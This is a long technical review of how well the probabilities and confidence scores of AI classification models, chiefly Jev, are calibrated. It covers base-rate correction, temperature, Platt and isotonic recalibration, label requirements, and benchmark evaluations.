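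The formula assumes that the base rate has changed but the distribution of texts within each class has not. *AdaPCLA* (2026), a paper on generating artificial patient records, gives a short proof under this assumption. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) imagine a bank where complaints rise from 10% to 40% of messages after an outage. The odds of "complaint" should then rise sixfold, so a predicted probability of 0.5 becomes 0.86. But an outage probably also changes what the complaints say, which would make the formula only approximate. The formula doesn't apply at all if two companies mean different things by "billing".

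With more than two options, the correction multiplies each option's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. This can change the answer. For example, a model trained on data where the three teams were equally common might give the support message probabilities of 0.840 for technical, 0.159 for billing and 0.001 for sales. If a company's real shares are 10% technical, 60% billing and 30% sales, the corrected probabilities are 0.467, 0.531 and 0.002, so the most probable team changes from technical to billing.

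Customers of a general model don't know its old base rate, and a question they have just invented may not have one. Iqbal and colleagues instead use the model's average output over a set of unlabelled examples, which equals the base rate of those examples if the model is calibrated on them.

They also estimate the new base rate without labels. They correct the probabilities using the current estimate, take the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate, and repeat. Suppose a model gives only scores of 0.9 and 0.1, is calibrated at a base rate of 50%, and is then used where the true rate is 10%. There, 18% of messages will score 0.9. The first estimate is the plain average of the scores, 0.244, and the next two are 0.162 and 0.132, approaching 0.10. The estimates approach the true rate because the model was calibrated to begin with. In Iqbal and colleagues' tests on Jev, the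 label-free correction helped a little where calibration was worst, and recalibrating with labels helped far more.

*Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) uses a simpler shift. It subtracts the average log-odds of a model's past forecasts from the log-odds of each new one and adds the log-odds of the historical base rate. This works when the forecasts are close together. When they are spread out, the average probability can differ from the base rate even though the average log-odds match. For example, if the base rate is 10% and two shifted forecasts have log-odds two above and two below the base rate's, their probabilities are about 45% and 1.5%, which average 23%.

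### Temperature, Platt and isotonic

A user with labelled examples can fit the correction directly, without knowing any base rate. The simplest method is temperature scaling, with the temperature T chosen to minimize log loss on those examples. With two options and T = 2, a probability of 0.9 has its log-odds halved from 2.20 to 1.10 and becomes 0.75. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. In their hands-on tutorial *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) credit Guo and colleagues with showing in 2017 that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated and that fitting this one number corrected them surprisingly well on most datasets.

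But temperature scaling can't turn 0.7 into 0.21. With two options, it leaves 0.5 unchanged and can't move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other. Roitman recommends refitting the temperature on 50 to 200 labelled examples when a model moves to a new domain, but this won't help with a yes-or-no question whose base rate has changed in this way. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows the same limit for models that state high confidence and are mostly wrong. On a set of school science questions, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of Gemma3-1B from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

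Platt scaling, from 1999, fits a slope a and a constant b:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Setting b to zero gives temperature scaling with T = 1/a. Setting a to 1 and b to −2.20 corrects from a 50% base rate to a 10% one. Platt scaling can repair overconfidence and a wrong base rate together, so it is the natural first choice for yes-or-no questions. For a choice among several options, the equivalent is one temperature plus a constant for each option, which is a lot to fit for a classifier with 77 options.

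Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the score rises, instead of using a formula. Suppose ten answers score 0.6, ten score 0.7 and ten score 0.8, and that 5, 8 and 6 of them are right. The last two groups are out of order, so the method pools them and assigns 14/20, or 0.7, to both scores. It can correct any distortion that preserves the order, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) warns that it overfits more easily. Merging scores can also leave a user few places to put a threshold. In *Provable Limits*, isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and to one in the worst cases.

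Khan and Misri compared the methods on Laya, using 1,065 questions that a language model had written and labelled. They grouped the questions by type and number of options, then fitted a separate correction for each group. The table lists how many labels each method needed to remove at least 35% of the average calibration error.

| Method | What it fits | Labels per group | What it can't repair |
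|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | one number | 10 | a wrong base rate |
| Platt | a slope and a constant | 20 | distortions that aren't a straight line in log-odds |
| Isotonic | a rising step function | 80 | a wrong order |

With 320 labels per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error, at 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling and 0.143 for the published probabilities.

### How many labels are enough

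The counts for Laya are small because the groups had plenty of both right and wrong answers. Rare outcomes need many more labels. When the base rate is 10%, an estimate of it from n random labels has a standard error of about 1/√(0.09n) in log-odds. With 50 labels, the corrected probability of 0.21 could plausibly be from 0.09 to 0.40, and with 200, from 0.14 to 0.29. Molas's figure of a few hundred labels is therefore about right for a question like this.

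*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. MedJev is an open decision model adapted to medical records. Its average predicted probability that a patient would die in hospital was 0.312, but only 2.6% died. Platt scaling on 50 labelled patients reduced the calibration error from 0.286 to about 0.03, but a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have a similar error, 0.026. At a death rate of 2.6%, about a quarter of random samples of 50 contain no deaths, and a correction fitted to such a sample can only push every prediction towards zero. The more valuable result is that MedJev ranked patients by risk very well without any labels (its AUROC was 0.926), so a larger labelled set could turn that ranking into useful probabilities.

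*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) reports the same problem with rare emotions in text. Small random samples often contained no positive examples. When the samples always included both classes, 25 labels did nearly as well as the full set, but in practice someone has to find the positive examples first.

A company that asks 50 questions about each message also needs 50 corrections, which takes 5,000 labels at 100 labels per correction. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) studies how well recalibration works with only a few labels per question, and cites methods that pull each question's correction towards the average of the others.

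The kind of label also matters. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the temperature that fits the distribution of people's answers was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high as the one that fits hard labels, across all nine tests. Recalibrating on majority votes would produce this pattern for the same reason that training on them does.

### What recalibration leaves broken

None of the three methods can repair a bad ranking. If emails scored at 0.3 are spam more often than emails scored at 0.8, isotonic regression can only give both the same probability. MedJev's AUROC was the same before and after recalibration.

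Errors that differ by topic are harder to notice. On Laya's questions with 12 options, the top answer had an average probability of 0.947 and was right 72.2% of the time. On those with three to five options, it had an average probability of 0.633 and was right 68.7% of the time. Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised the overall calibration error from 0.073 to 0.173, because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Fitting a separate temperature to each group reduced the groups' average error from 0.143 to 0.073, or to 0.099 when Khan and Misri tested each source of questions with temperatures fitted on the others. The 0.099 figure is the better guide to new data.

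Some of that gain comes from correcting a poorly chosen temperature. Laya already applies a temperature of 0.5 to its 12-option questions, which sharpens the probabilities, but a temperature between about 1.1 and 2.1 would suit these data better. Grouping questions by number of options is also too coarse. Within the three-to-five-option group, Laya was underconfident by 22 points in Japanese and overconfident by 15 in Arabic. A user could fit a separate correction for each language, but would have fewer labels to fit each one.

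Recalibration may also be unnecessary. Khan and Misri looked for a rule that would answer as many questions as possible with about 10% errors and pass the rest to a person. With a single threshold, the rule answered 6.9% of the questions using the published probabilities and 46.3% after recalibration. With a separate threshold for each group, it answered 45.4% without recalibration. A user who only needs to decide which cases to pass on can use labelled data to choose a threshold for each group instead of recalibrating the probabilities.

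### Putting the base rate in the prompt

Molas's argument assumes that both companies send the same input, but Company B can add that 10% of its email is spam, or describe how it divides work between its teams. If the model then returned the true probability given the text and this information, it would be calibrated at both companies. The calculation at the start of this section applies only to a model that lacks this information.

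Current models probably would not use the information properly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) told six open language models that either 20% or 80% of a set of German texts came from an AI, then asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. By the odds formula, going from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77. The pretrained models shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount, while five of the six versions trained further as assistants shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. One model's shift also roughly halved when the prompt gave the share of human texts before the share of AI texts. Errors of this size would put the email scored at 0.7 anywhere between 0.67 and less than 0.001, when the right answer is 0.21.

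Laubrock didn't test decision models, and a supplier could train one on constructed problems with stated base rates. But Molas cites a user's report that Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 chance of landing heads, even though the question contained the answer. This is one anecdote, but for now it seems safer to apply a known base rate in code, or to fit the constant with Platt scaling, than to rely on the model's arithmetic.

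Uncorrected probabilities can be well calibrated even when users have no labels of their own. On three sets of medical exam questions and case vignettes, MedJev's calibration error was between 0.028 and 0.063 without any local data. A correction fitted on other data can make calibration worse. A temperature fitted on one of those exams raised the error on a set of diagnostic cases from 0.071 to 0.112. A reasonable plan is to start with the supplier's probabilities, send doubtful cases to staff and keep their answers as labels. Staff should also check a random sample of the cases that the software handled alone, because otherwise there will be no labels for the high scores, where an unnoticed error does the most harm.

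### When a set of answers is enough

Conformal prediction uses the user's labels to return a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, rather than to correct the probabilities. With 99 labelled messages, the user takes the probability the model gave the right option in each and finds the tenth lowest. If that is 0.15, the set for a new message includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. The options for the support message have probabilities of 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001, so its set is technical and billing.

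The right option will be in the set at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. This suits a clerk who picks from a shortlist, or a screening step that must rarely miss the right diagnosis. Software that weighs a gain of one euro against a loss of four needs a probability for each answer instead. Molas's objection still applies. The 90% holds only if new messages come from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, and it is an average over all messages, so the rate can be much lower for one topic or language.

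## Does a separate confidence add anything to the probabilities?

Suppose recalibration has worked, so that 84% of the messages a classifier assigns a 0.84 probability of "technical" belong to the technical team. A confidence that predicts whether the top answer is right should average 0.84 for those messages, which the user can already read from the choice distribution. If the distribution is exactly right for every message, a separate confidence in correctness is redundant.

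Calibration is a weaker condition because it concerns only the average of a group. Suppose the top answer gets a probability of 0.7 on each of 1,000 messages and is right on 700 of them. A confidence head might split these into 500 messages where the top answer is right 90% of the time and 500 where it is right half the time. As before, a right automatic decision gains one euro and a wrong one loses four. Acting on all 1,000 messages would lose an average of 50 cents per message, so a user with only the choice distribution would act on none. A user who also had the confidence head would act on the better half and gain 250 euros.

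But then the classifier should have given those two halves 0.9 and 0.5. Once the developer puts the head's information into the choice distribution, the head is redundant again. A confidence in correctness can therefore only add information that the distribution leaves out. This is still useful if the classifier is frozen or belongs to someone else. Subramani and colleagues found a gain of this kind when they added information from a model's inner layers to its final probability.

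### The coin and the kiosk in numbers

The argument changes if the confidence predicts how far the choice distribution is from the true one. Take the fair coin and the Madrid kiosk, with two possible colours for the kiosk, and a model that answers (0.5, 0.5) to both:

| | Fair coin | Kiosk |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Expected log loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Part that no model could avoid (entropy) | 0.693 | 0 |
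| Part due to the model's ignorance (KL divergence) | 0 | 0.693 |

The log loss is the sum of the two rows below it. Both questions have the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), so no function of those probabilities can return 0 for one question and 0.693 for the other. A separate confidence can therefore add information here, even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

A separate confidence is useful in practice for deciding what to do about a doubtful answer. Suppose a clerk can look up anything that has a settled answer, at a cost of ten cents. For a message like the kiosk, the lookup gains one euro by replacing a 50/50 guess with a correct decision, or 90 cents after the cost of the lookup. For a message like the coin, which has no settled answer, the lookup wastes ten cents.

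The idea of separating confidence from probability is much older than language models. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, discusses the popular objection that the Bayesian account of belief has no place for what the economist Keynes called the "weight of evidence". Hill gives the IPCC (the UN's climate science panel) and the US Defense Intelligence Agency as examples of organizations that use confidence when they assess uncertainty.

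### Why one label per example can't teach it

A model could be trained on either of two sets of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, with one label per question. In the first set, every question is about a new toss of a fair coin. In the second, every question is about a settled fact that the model cannot work out, and half the answers are "yes". Both sets have about 5,000 "yes" labels in no predictable order, so any loss that compares the model's outputs with single labels will have the same expected value on both, whatever the outputs are. Training will therefore produce the same confidence on both, although the correct error estimate is 0 for the first set and 0.693 for the second.

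A mixed training set doesn't solve this. The backbone can easily distinguish questions about coins from questions about kiosks, but the single labels don't indicate which kind deserves more confidence. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as the larger model that Ahdritz and colleagues used.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) studies this limit for models that output a distribution over distributions. Instead of giving "technical" 0.7, such a model might report that the true probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The paper examines whether any loss would reward a model for reporting such a belief honestly when training compares the report only with single outcomes.

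Write R for the report, L(R, k) for its loss when option k occurs, and m_k for the average probability of option k under the model's actual belief. The expected loss is

Σ m_k L(R, k)

The expected loss depends on the model's belief only through its averages. A model that assigns equal probability to 0.9 and 0.5 has the same averages as a model that is certain of 0.7, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. No loss can therefore make the honest report the single best one for both models. A proper scoring rule for ordinary probabilities doesn't have this problem, because the model only has to report the average.

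Bengs and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, that honesty can't even tie for best under conditions they consider reasonable. This claim is too strong, because the Brier score of the average probability meets one of their sets of conditions for yes-or-no questions, and honesty ties for best under it. But that score ignores the spread, so the practical conclusion still holds.

### What a second label adds

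If each question gets a second, independent label, the two labels always agree when two passers-by report the colour of the kiosk, but only half the time when they come from two tosses of a coin.

This difference is enough to train a confidence head. For a yes-or-no question with true probability p, model probability q and independent labels y₁ and y₂ (each 0 or 1),

E[(q − y₁)(q − y₂)] = (q − p)²

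because each bracket averages q − p, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. At q = 0.5, the product on the left is 0.25 when the labels agree and −0.25 when they differ. For the coin it averages 0, and for the kiosk it is always 0.25. A head trained with squared error to predict this product will learn the squared error of the choice probability, although nobody has told it the value of p.

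With more options, the developer adds up the products for all of them. If the true distribution is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the model gives the overconfident answer (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the sum averages 0.065, which is the squared distance between the two distributions. The same method can't give an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, because the KL divergence includes the entropy of p, and no fixed number of labels gives an unbiased estimate of entropy.

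The product is a noisy target. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, its average is 0.04 and its standard deviation is 0.12, so estimating the average to within 0.01 takes about 150 pairs of labels on similar messages. But 10,000 labels cover 5,000 messages with two labels each and only 100 messages with 100 labels each, and a head must be trained on varied messages to work on new ones.

The second label must come from repeating the process that produced the first. If two people report the same coin toss, they always agree, so the toss will look like a settled fact, as the kiosk is. If annotators are careless, they will disagree about settled facts, which will then look random. Many outcomes happen only once, so the process can't be repeated. A hospital can ask a second doctor for a diagnosis, but it can't observe a second time whether the same patient survives.

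A developer can also train the model to predict both labels together, as Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2024, which needs only ordinary log loss on the pair. For example, if the model gives 0.7 to a group of messages, half with a true probability of 0.9 and half with 0.5, both labels will be "technical" in (0.81 + 0.25)/2, or 53%, of cases. After seeing one "technical" label, the model should therefore raise its prediction for the second from 0.70 to 0.53/0.70, or 0.76. If every message in the group had a true probability of 0.7, the prediction would stay at 0.70. The size of the increase therefore measures how uncertain the model was about the true probability.

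We can also use the pairs to calculate the variance of the true probabilities, which is 0.53 − 0.70² = 0.04. The true probabilities therefore typically lie 0.2 away from the 0.7 that the model gave.

Ahdritz and colleagues call the matching standard higher-order calibration. Among the inputs for which a model reports "0.9 or 0.5, equally likely", the true probability should be 0.9 for half and 0.5 for the other half. Ordinary calibration requires only that the average be 0.7. Two labels per input are enough to check the average and variance of the true probabilities, but not their whole distribution. For example, "0.8 with a chance of 80%, otherwise 0.3" has the same average and variance. If automating a message breaks even at a probability of 0.8, half the messages would be worth automating under the first distribution, but none would earn anything under the second. More labels per input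 reduce this ambiguity, and knowing the label distribution for each input removes it.

Such a report doesn't show which messages are at 0.9. If the model could distinguish them, it should have given them a higher probability. So, unlike a confidence in correctness, this kind of confidence can't be incorporated into the choice distribution.

### Dirichlet outputs

Prior networks and evidential learning, two families of methods from around 2018, try to get both the choice probabilities and the confidence from one head. The head returns a positive number for each option, and these numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability distributions. Dividing each parameter by their total gives the choice probabilities, and the total serves as the confidence. For example, the parameters (7, 2, 1) and (70, 20, 10) both give (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but the standard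 deviation of the first probability is 0.14 with the smaller total and 0.05 with the larger one.

This is a neat format, but developers usually train it on one hard label per example. Bengs and colleagues give the typical loss for a Dirichlet Q as

L = (average of the ordinary loss over distributions drawn from Q) + λ KL(Q‖uniform)

The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second discourages the model from claiming too much certainty about them.

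For a yes-or-no question with squared error, the first term equals (m − y)² plus the variance of Q, where m is the average probability. On its own, this term is lowest when the variance is zero, which means complete certainty about the probability. The second term keeps the variance above zero, but λ then determines the spread. If the labels are half "yes" and half "no", minimizing this loss gives a standard deviation of 0.22 with λ = 0.13 and 0.11 with λ = 0.024. At each λ, the standard deviation is the same for the coin and the kiosk, so the confidence the model reports reflects the developer's choice of λ.

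A network trained this way may still report a wider spread on unfamiliar inputs because of how it happens to extrapolate, and that could be useful for ranking. But the loss doesn't reward this, and the size of the spread means little. Bengs and colleagues had already shown in a 2022 paper that the existing losses of this kind don't reward honest reports.

They conclude that a loss would have to compare the report with observed probabilities instead of outcomes, and that such data can't exist even in principle, because each input has only one true distribution. That is right for a single input, but a model treats many inputs as alike, and their true distributions differ. A set of urn problems, or of messages with 100 votes each, records those differences. Training a Dirichlet head to give high density to the recorded distributions rewards it for reporting the right spread. The criticism therefore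 applies to the usual training data more than to the Dirichlet format.

### Jev's confidence is probably arithmetic

Jev's quick-start answer for the support message, (0.840, 0.159, 0.001), came with a confidence of 0.596, close to the 0.594 given by one minus the normalized entropy. Another common measure of concentration fits even better. Add up the squares of the K probabilities and rescale the sum so that a uniform distribution gets 0 and certainty gets 1:

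(K Σ p_k² − 1) / (K − 1) = (3 × 0.7309 − 1) / 2 = 0.596

One example isn't enough to distinguish the two formulas, since either could give 0.596 from the unrounded probabilities. Some other obvious candidates don't fit. The gap between the top two probabilities is 0.681, and the top probability rescaled in the same way is 0.760. A learned confidence could match by coincidence, but only if it fell in a range less than 0.01 wide.

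The introduction to TypeSafe AI's documentation says that code can use the confidence to decide "whether and how to act" on an answer, but it doesn't give a formula for the confidence. Hume thinks Jev calculates it from the probabilities, and the arithmetic supports this view. So does the lack of a confidence for yes-or-no questions, where a trained head could be just as useful. The confidence is therefore much more likely to be calculated than learned, though the published example doesn't prove it.

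The same quick-start response in *Jev 図解ガイド* also includes a question about how irritated the customer is, on levels from 0 to 2. It gives a score of 1.035 and a confidence of 0.842, but not the probabilities of the levels. If the score is the weighted average of the levels and the confidence is computed from the squares of the probabilities, the probabilities must be about 0.010, 0.945 and 0.045. If the confidence is computed from the entropy instead, they must be about 0.002, 0.961 and 0.037. Anyone who repeats the request can check whether the actual probabilities match either set.

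Users who set thresholds need to know what the confidence measures. According to the guide, one of TypeSafe's recommended patterns is to let a balance enquiry through at a confidence of 0.6 but to ask for confirmation of a money transfer unless the confidence exceeds 0.85. Under the sum of squares with two options, a confidence of 0.6 corresponds to a top probability of 0.89, and 0.85 corresponds to 0.96, though a reader might take 0.85 itself for the chance that the answer is right.

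The confidence also depends on the number of options. If one option has a probability of 0.84, another has 0.16 and any others have zero, the confidence is 0.46 with two options, 0.60 with three and 0.70 with ten. Adding options with zero probability therefore raises the confidence, even though the top answer is no more likely to be right. The confidence can also rank answers wrongly. The distribution (0.60, 0.40, 0) gets 0.28 and (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) gets 0.18, although the top answer in the second is more likely to be right. For a decision that depends on being right, the top probability is the better number to use.

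A confidence calculated from the distribution also reflects every mistake in it. In the report that Molas relays, Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 chance of heads. The KL divergence from the true distribution is 0.61, a very large error. If Jev gave the same probabilities to a choice between heads and tails, the sum of squares would give a confidence of 0.71, higher than for the support message.

### What trained confidences learn

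A trained head might do better if it learns more than a summary of the probabilities. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) tested this on ten small open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. It used roughly 10,000 science, 100,000 medical and 100,000 arithmetic multiple-choice questions, with different topics for training and testing.

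For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. They trained LoRA and a linear head to predict this probability from the question and its options, before any answer. Without training, the models' verbal confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with this probability. After training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with it on the test topics.

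That looks like a success, but Yax and colleagues also compared the trained confidence with the concentration of the model's answers, which they define as one minus the normalized entropy. That is one of the two formulas that fit Jev's published confidence. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test questions | With the probability of the right option | With the concentration of the answers |
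|---|---|---|
| Medicine, new topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, similar to the training problems | 0.99 | 0.84 |

Across all ten models, the confidence followed concentration more closely than accuracy on science and medicine (by 0.12 on average), and accuracy more closely than concentration on arithmetic (by 0.27). This is probably because the arithmetic test problems were very similar to the training problems, while test topics such as ophthalmology were new. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also switched to following concentration. Across 38,581 test questions, the confidence followed concentration more closely the further a question was from the nearest training questions.

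The two signals differ when a model reliably picks the same wrong answer. Qwen's accuracy was near zero on many such medical questions, yet the head often predicted high accuracy. It never predicted less than 25%, the chance of guessing correctly. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case such errors may be undetectable from the model's internal state. The head can do better on familiar topics because it has learned how often the model is right about them, as an outside observer could.

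The head isn't simply copying the output layer. When the researchers attached it to the middle of the network, its output still tracked how concentrated the probabilities were but mostly stopped tracking accuracy.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that after Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned, the internal states behind its stated confidence contained more information about how unsure it was among the answer options.

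So away from its training data, a trained confidence seems to reproduce mostly what a user could calculate directly from the choice distribution. It could still add some information, even though it follows concentration closely. For Qwen on medicine, the confidence would add nothing to a linear prediction of accuracy if concentration had a correlation of 0.81/0.94, or 0.86, with accuracy. If that correlation is lower, the confidence does add something. The questions were also all factual, so every doubt was of the kiosk kind, and the study couldn't test whether a head can identify doubt of the coin kind.

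Two studies of stated confidence are more encouraging. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 quiz questions. The confidence they stated with their answers separated right answers from wrong ones far better (AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937) than agreement with three further samples did (0.765 and 0.790). All three samples agreed with four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, so agreement couldn't have revealed those errors. However, three samples are a crude substitute for the full choice distribution, and the AUROCs are rough because there were so few errors.

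Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did have the probability distribution over the choices. They gave four large models 1,000 four-option questions, recorded the temperature-scaled probability of each chosen answer, and separately asked how sure the model was. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In all four models, the stated confidence helped predict when the model would abstain, even after controlling for the answer's probability, but it was worse than that probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal states contained more information about confidence than either number.

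These models therefore contain information that the choice distribution leaves out, but abstaining isn't the same as being wrong. The best evidence that a head can turn hidden information into a useful second number is still the experiment by Ahdritz and colleagues, whose heads learned the coin-or-kiosk distinction using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth.

### An experiment that would decide it

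A user could test whether Jev calculates its confidence from its probabilities. They could send a few hundred questions, some about fair chances and some about facts that Jev can't know, and compare the confidences of answers with the same probabilities. If the confidences always match to within rounding, it does. One clear mismatch between questions with the same number of options would show that it doesn't. At Jev's price, the test costs less than a cent.

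For trained heads in general, the experiment should start with a classifier whose choice distribution is already recalibrated, so that any improvement from the confidence doesn't come from correcting general overconfidence. Each question needs a known distribution or about 100 votes. The researchers would train the head on some kinds of question and test it on others.

To measure whether the confidence helps predict correctness, the researchers would fit one predictor to the choice distribution alone and another to the distribution and the confidence together, then compare their log loss on new answers. Suppose the confidence splits answers given a probability of 0.7 into two halves. If the halves are right 75% and 65% of the time, about 650 such answers would usually be enough to detect the difference. If they are right 90% and 50% of the time, about 40 would be enough. The researchers should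 also retrain the choice distribution on the labels used to train the confidence head. If adding the confidence then no longer improves the predictions, it was only making up for a weak distribution.

To measure whether the head can detect when the model lacks knowledge, they would pair questions that get the same choice distribution, one where it is close to the truth and one where it is far off. A head that has learned only to give high confidence on coins and low confidence on kiosks would pass an easy version of this test, so the pairs should include urn puzzles that the model gets wrong and facts about which it is rightly unsure because the sources disagree. Any confidence calculated from the distribution alone will tie on every pair and so score exactly 50%, counting each tie as half. A head that scores clearly higher on kinds of question absent from its training would be adding information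 that the probabilities don't contain.

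## Does calibration hold on data the model was not trained on?

TypeSafe hasn't published calibration results on public benchmarks, so most of the evidence about Jev comes from outsiders. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, with 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets. The team wrote one fixed question template per dataset and gave Jev no examples.

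On the 22 datasets that ask for a choice among options, Jev's median calibration error was 0.028, which is good. But the errors ranged from 0.003 for identifying languages to 0.279 for naming the emotion in a short text. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and most overconfident on those it often got wrong, such as the emotion data, where its accuracy was 58.5%.

Bad labels may explain part of that. The emotion labels come from hashtags, which are a poor record of what people feel. If a tenth of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a model that is always right and always certain will look overconfident by ten percentage points.

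Deußer and colleagues gave two general language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, the same requests as Jev and read the probabilities of the option labels. Over 33 datasets, the average calibration error was 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for Qwen and 0.184 for Gemma. A general model can therefore be fairly well calibrated on many tasks without local labels, and it doesn't seem to need TypeSafe's training method.

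Jev's separate confidence helped pick out reliable answers. On Banking77, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% when Deußer and colleagues kept only the more confident half. They also report that Jev's documentation gives a formula for this number, (K p_max − 1)/(K − 1), where p_max is the top probability. Jev therefore almost certainly calculates its confidence from the distribution, although the formula gives 0.760 for the quick-start support message and Jev returned 0.596. TypeSafe may have changed the formula.

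### Benchmarks the model may have seen

Public datasets are a weak test of performance on new data if the supplier trained on them, and one result looks suspicious. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, yet on the MMLU exam questions it got 94.3% right in subjects that need calculation and 91.3% in the others. Qwen did clearly worse in the calculation subjects (74.7% against 83.0%).

Moving the options to different letters didn't change Jev's accuracy, so it hadn't just memorized the letters. Its accuracy fell to 31.5% without the question, so it hadn't just memorized the sets of options either. It could still have learned whole questions with their answers, which Deußer and colleagues consider the most plausible explanation. If so, its calibration error of 0.025 on MMLU is weak evidence of how well calibrated it is on unfamiliar questions.

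Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, avoided the problem by writing programs that generate new support tickets, phishing emails and other texts. A stated rule determines each label. For example, a ticket's priority is the urgency of the request, plus one if the customer is angry and one if they are on the enterprise plan. A request to change an email address has an urgency of 1, so it gets a priority of 3 if it comes from an angry enterprise customer.

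They compared each calibration error with the error that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance on the same number of items. Almost every error was above that level, both for Jev and for five open checkpoints. But Jev was now underconfident on all the ticket and phishing questions. One reason for the reversal may be that the labels were computed from a rule and so contain no mistakes. The texts are also artificial. They were made from a few templates, so they are new to the model but not much like real mail.

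### Errors of scale

A model can rank cases well and still give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports this for search results. (Two of its four authors work for a company, Keenable.) The data came from TREC, a series of search evaluations in which human assessors grade how relevant a passage is to a query. Among 2,786 graded query-passage pairs from DL21, the 2021 set, only 66% of those that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. The other six models, including Perplexity's Decider, also gave probabilities that were too high.

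They then fitted Platt scaling on 2,257 pairs from DL19, the 2019 set, and applied it unchanged to DL21, which has new queries and a new collection of passages. Jev's calibration error fell by about half, and its Brier score fell from 0.213 to 0.147.

Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that Jev was overconfident in the middle of the range. Jev was certain (1.0) on 41% of the messages, and 97.5% of those answers were right. But only 44% of the answers it rated between 0.6 and 0.7 were right. Islam works for Verne, which does this kind of engineering for clients and may gain if readers decide that Jev needs expert tuning. The result is still credible because the overall error of 0.086 nearly matches the 0.087 that Deußer and colleagues measured on the full test set.

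Islam also cites figures from *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), in which Rafe and Das audited Jev on Texas police reports of road crashes. Jev was slightly underconfident on those reports. The table shows the effect of a simple correction in each case.

| Data | Direction of Jev's error | Correction | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search passages (DL21) | overconfident | Platt, 2,257 labels from DL19 | 0.211 | 0.100 |
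| Banking messages | overconfident | temperature, 50 labels | 0.092 | 0.059 |
| Police crash reports | underconfident | Platt or isotonic | 0.023 | 0.007 |

The corrections removed between a third and 70% of the error. On the banking messages, using 400 labels instead of 50 only reduced the error to 0.058, so the remaining error probably comes from distortions that a single temperature can't fix.

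Roitman cites an evaluation in which Jev's calibration error was 0.246 and Laya's was 0.081. These figures should be treated with more caution because they come from a competitor, the project behind Laya, and because Laya's error was measured after temperature scaling.

Poorly scaled probabilities can lead to bad decisions even when the top answers are good. In one TypedBench test, missing a phishing email counted as much as 20 false alarms. A user with calibrated probabilities should then flag every email with more than a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of being phishing. Jev was so underconfident about legitimate mail that this rule flagged 498 of the 500 emails.

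Rare labels cause a similar problem. When Deußer and colleagues asked separate yes-or-no questions about many possible labels for the same text, the average probability of "yes" was 0.209, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. On a set of contract clauses, choosing a threshold for each label on 1,000 other examples raised the F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of real cases found.)

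Better probabilities don't always lead to much better decisions. Zhuang and colleagues used probabilities to decide how many passages to return for each query. Recalibration raised Jev's F1 score only from 0.618 to 0.638, because it doesn't change the order of the passages.

### Wording, order and added options

Some of the effect of wording is also an error of scale. Zhuang and colleagues asked the relevance question in eight ways, and Jev's Brier score on DL21 ranged from 0.196 to 0.322. After they fitted a separate correction for each wording, none scored worse than 0.156. A user can therefore choose one wording, collect labels and fit a correction, but would need to refit it if the wording changed.

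In TypedBench, rewording changed the models' answers, which temperature scaling can't correct. Jev's accuracy varied by 24 points across restatements of the same priority rule, more than that of any of the open decision models. On the phishing emails, Jev's accuracy dropped by 23 points when the question became "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?"

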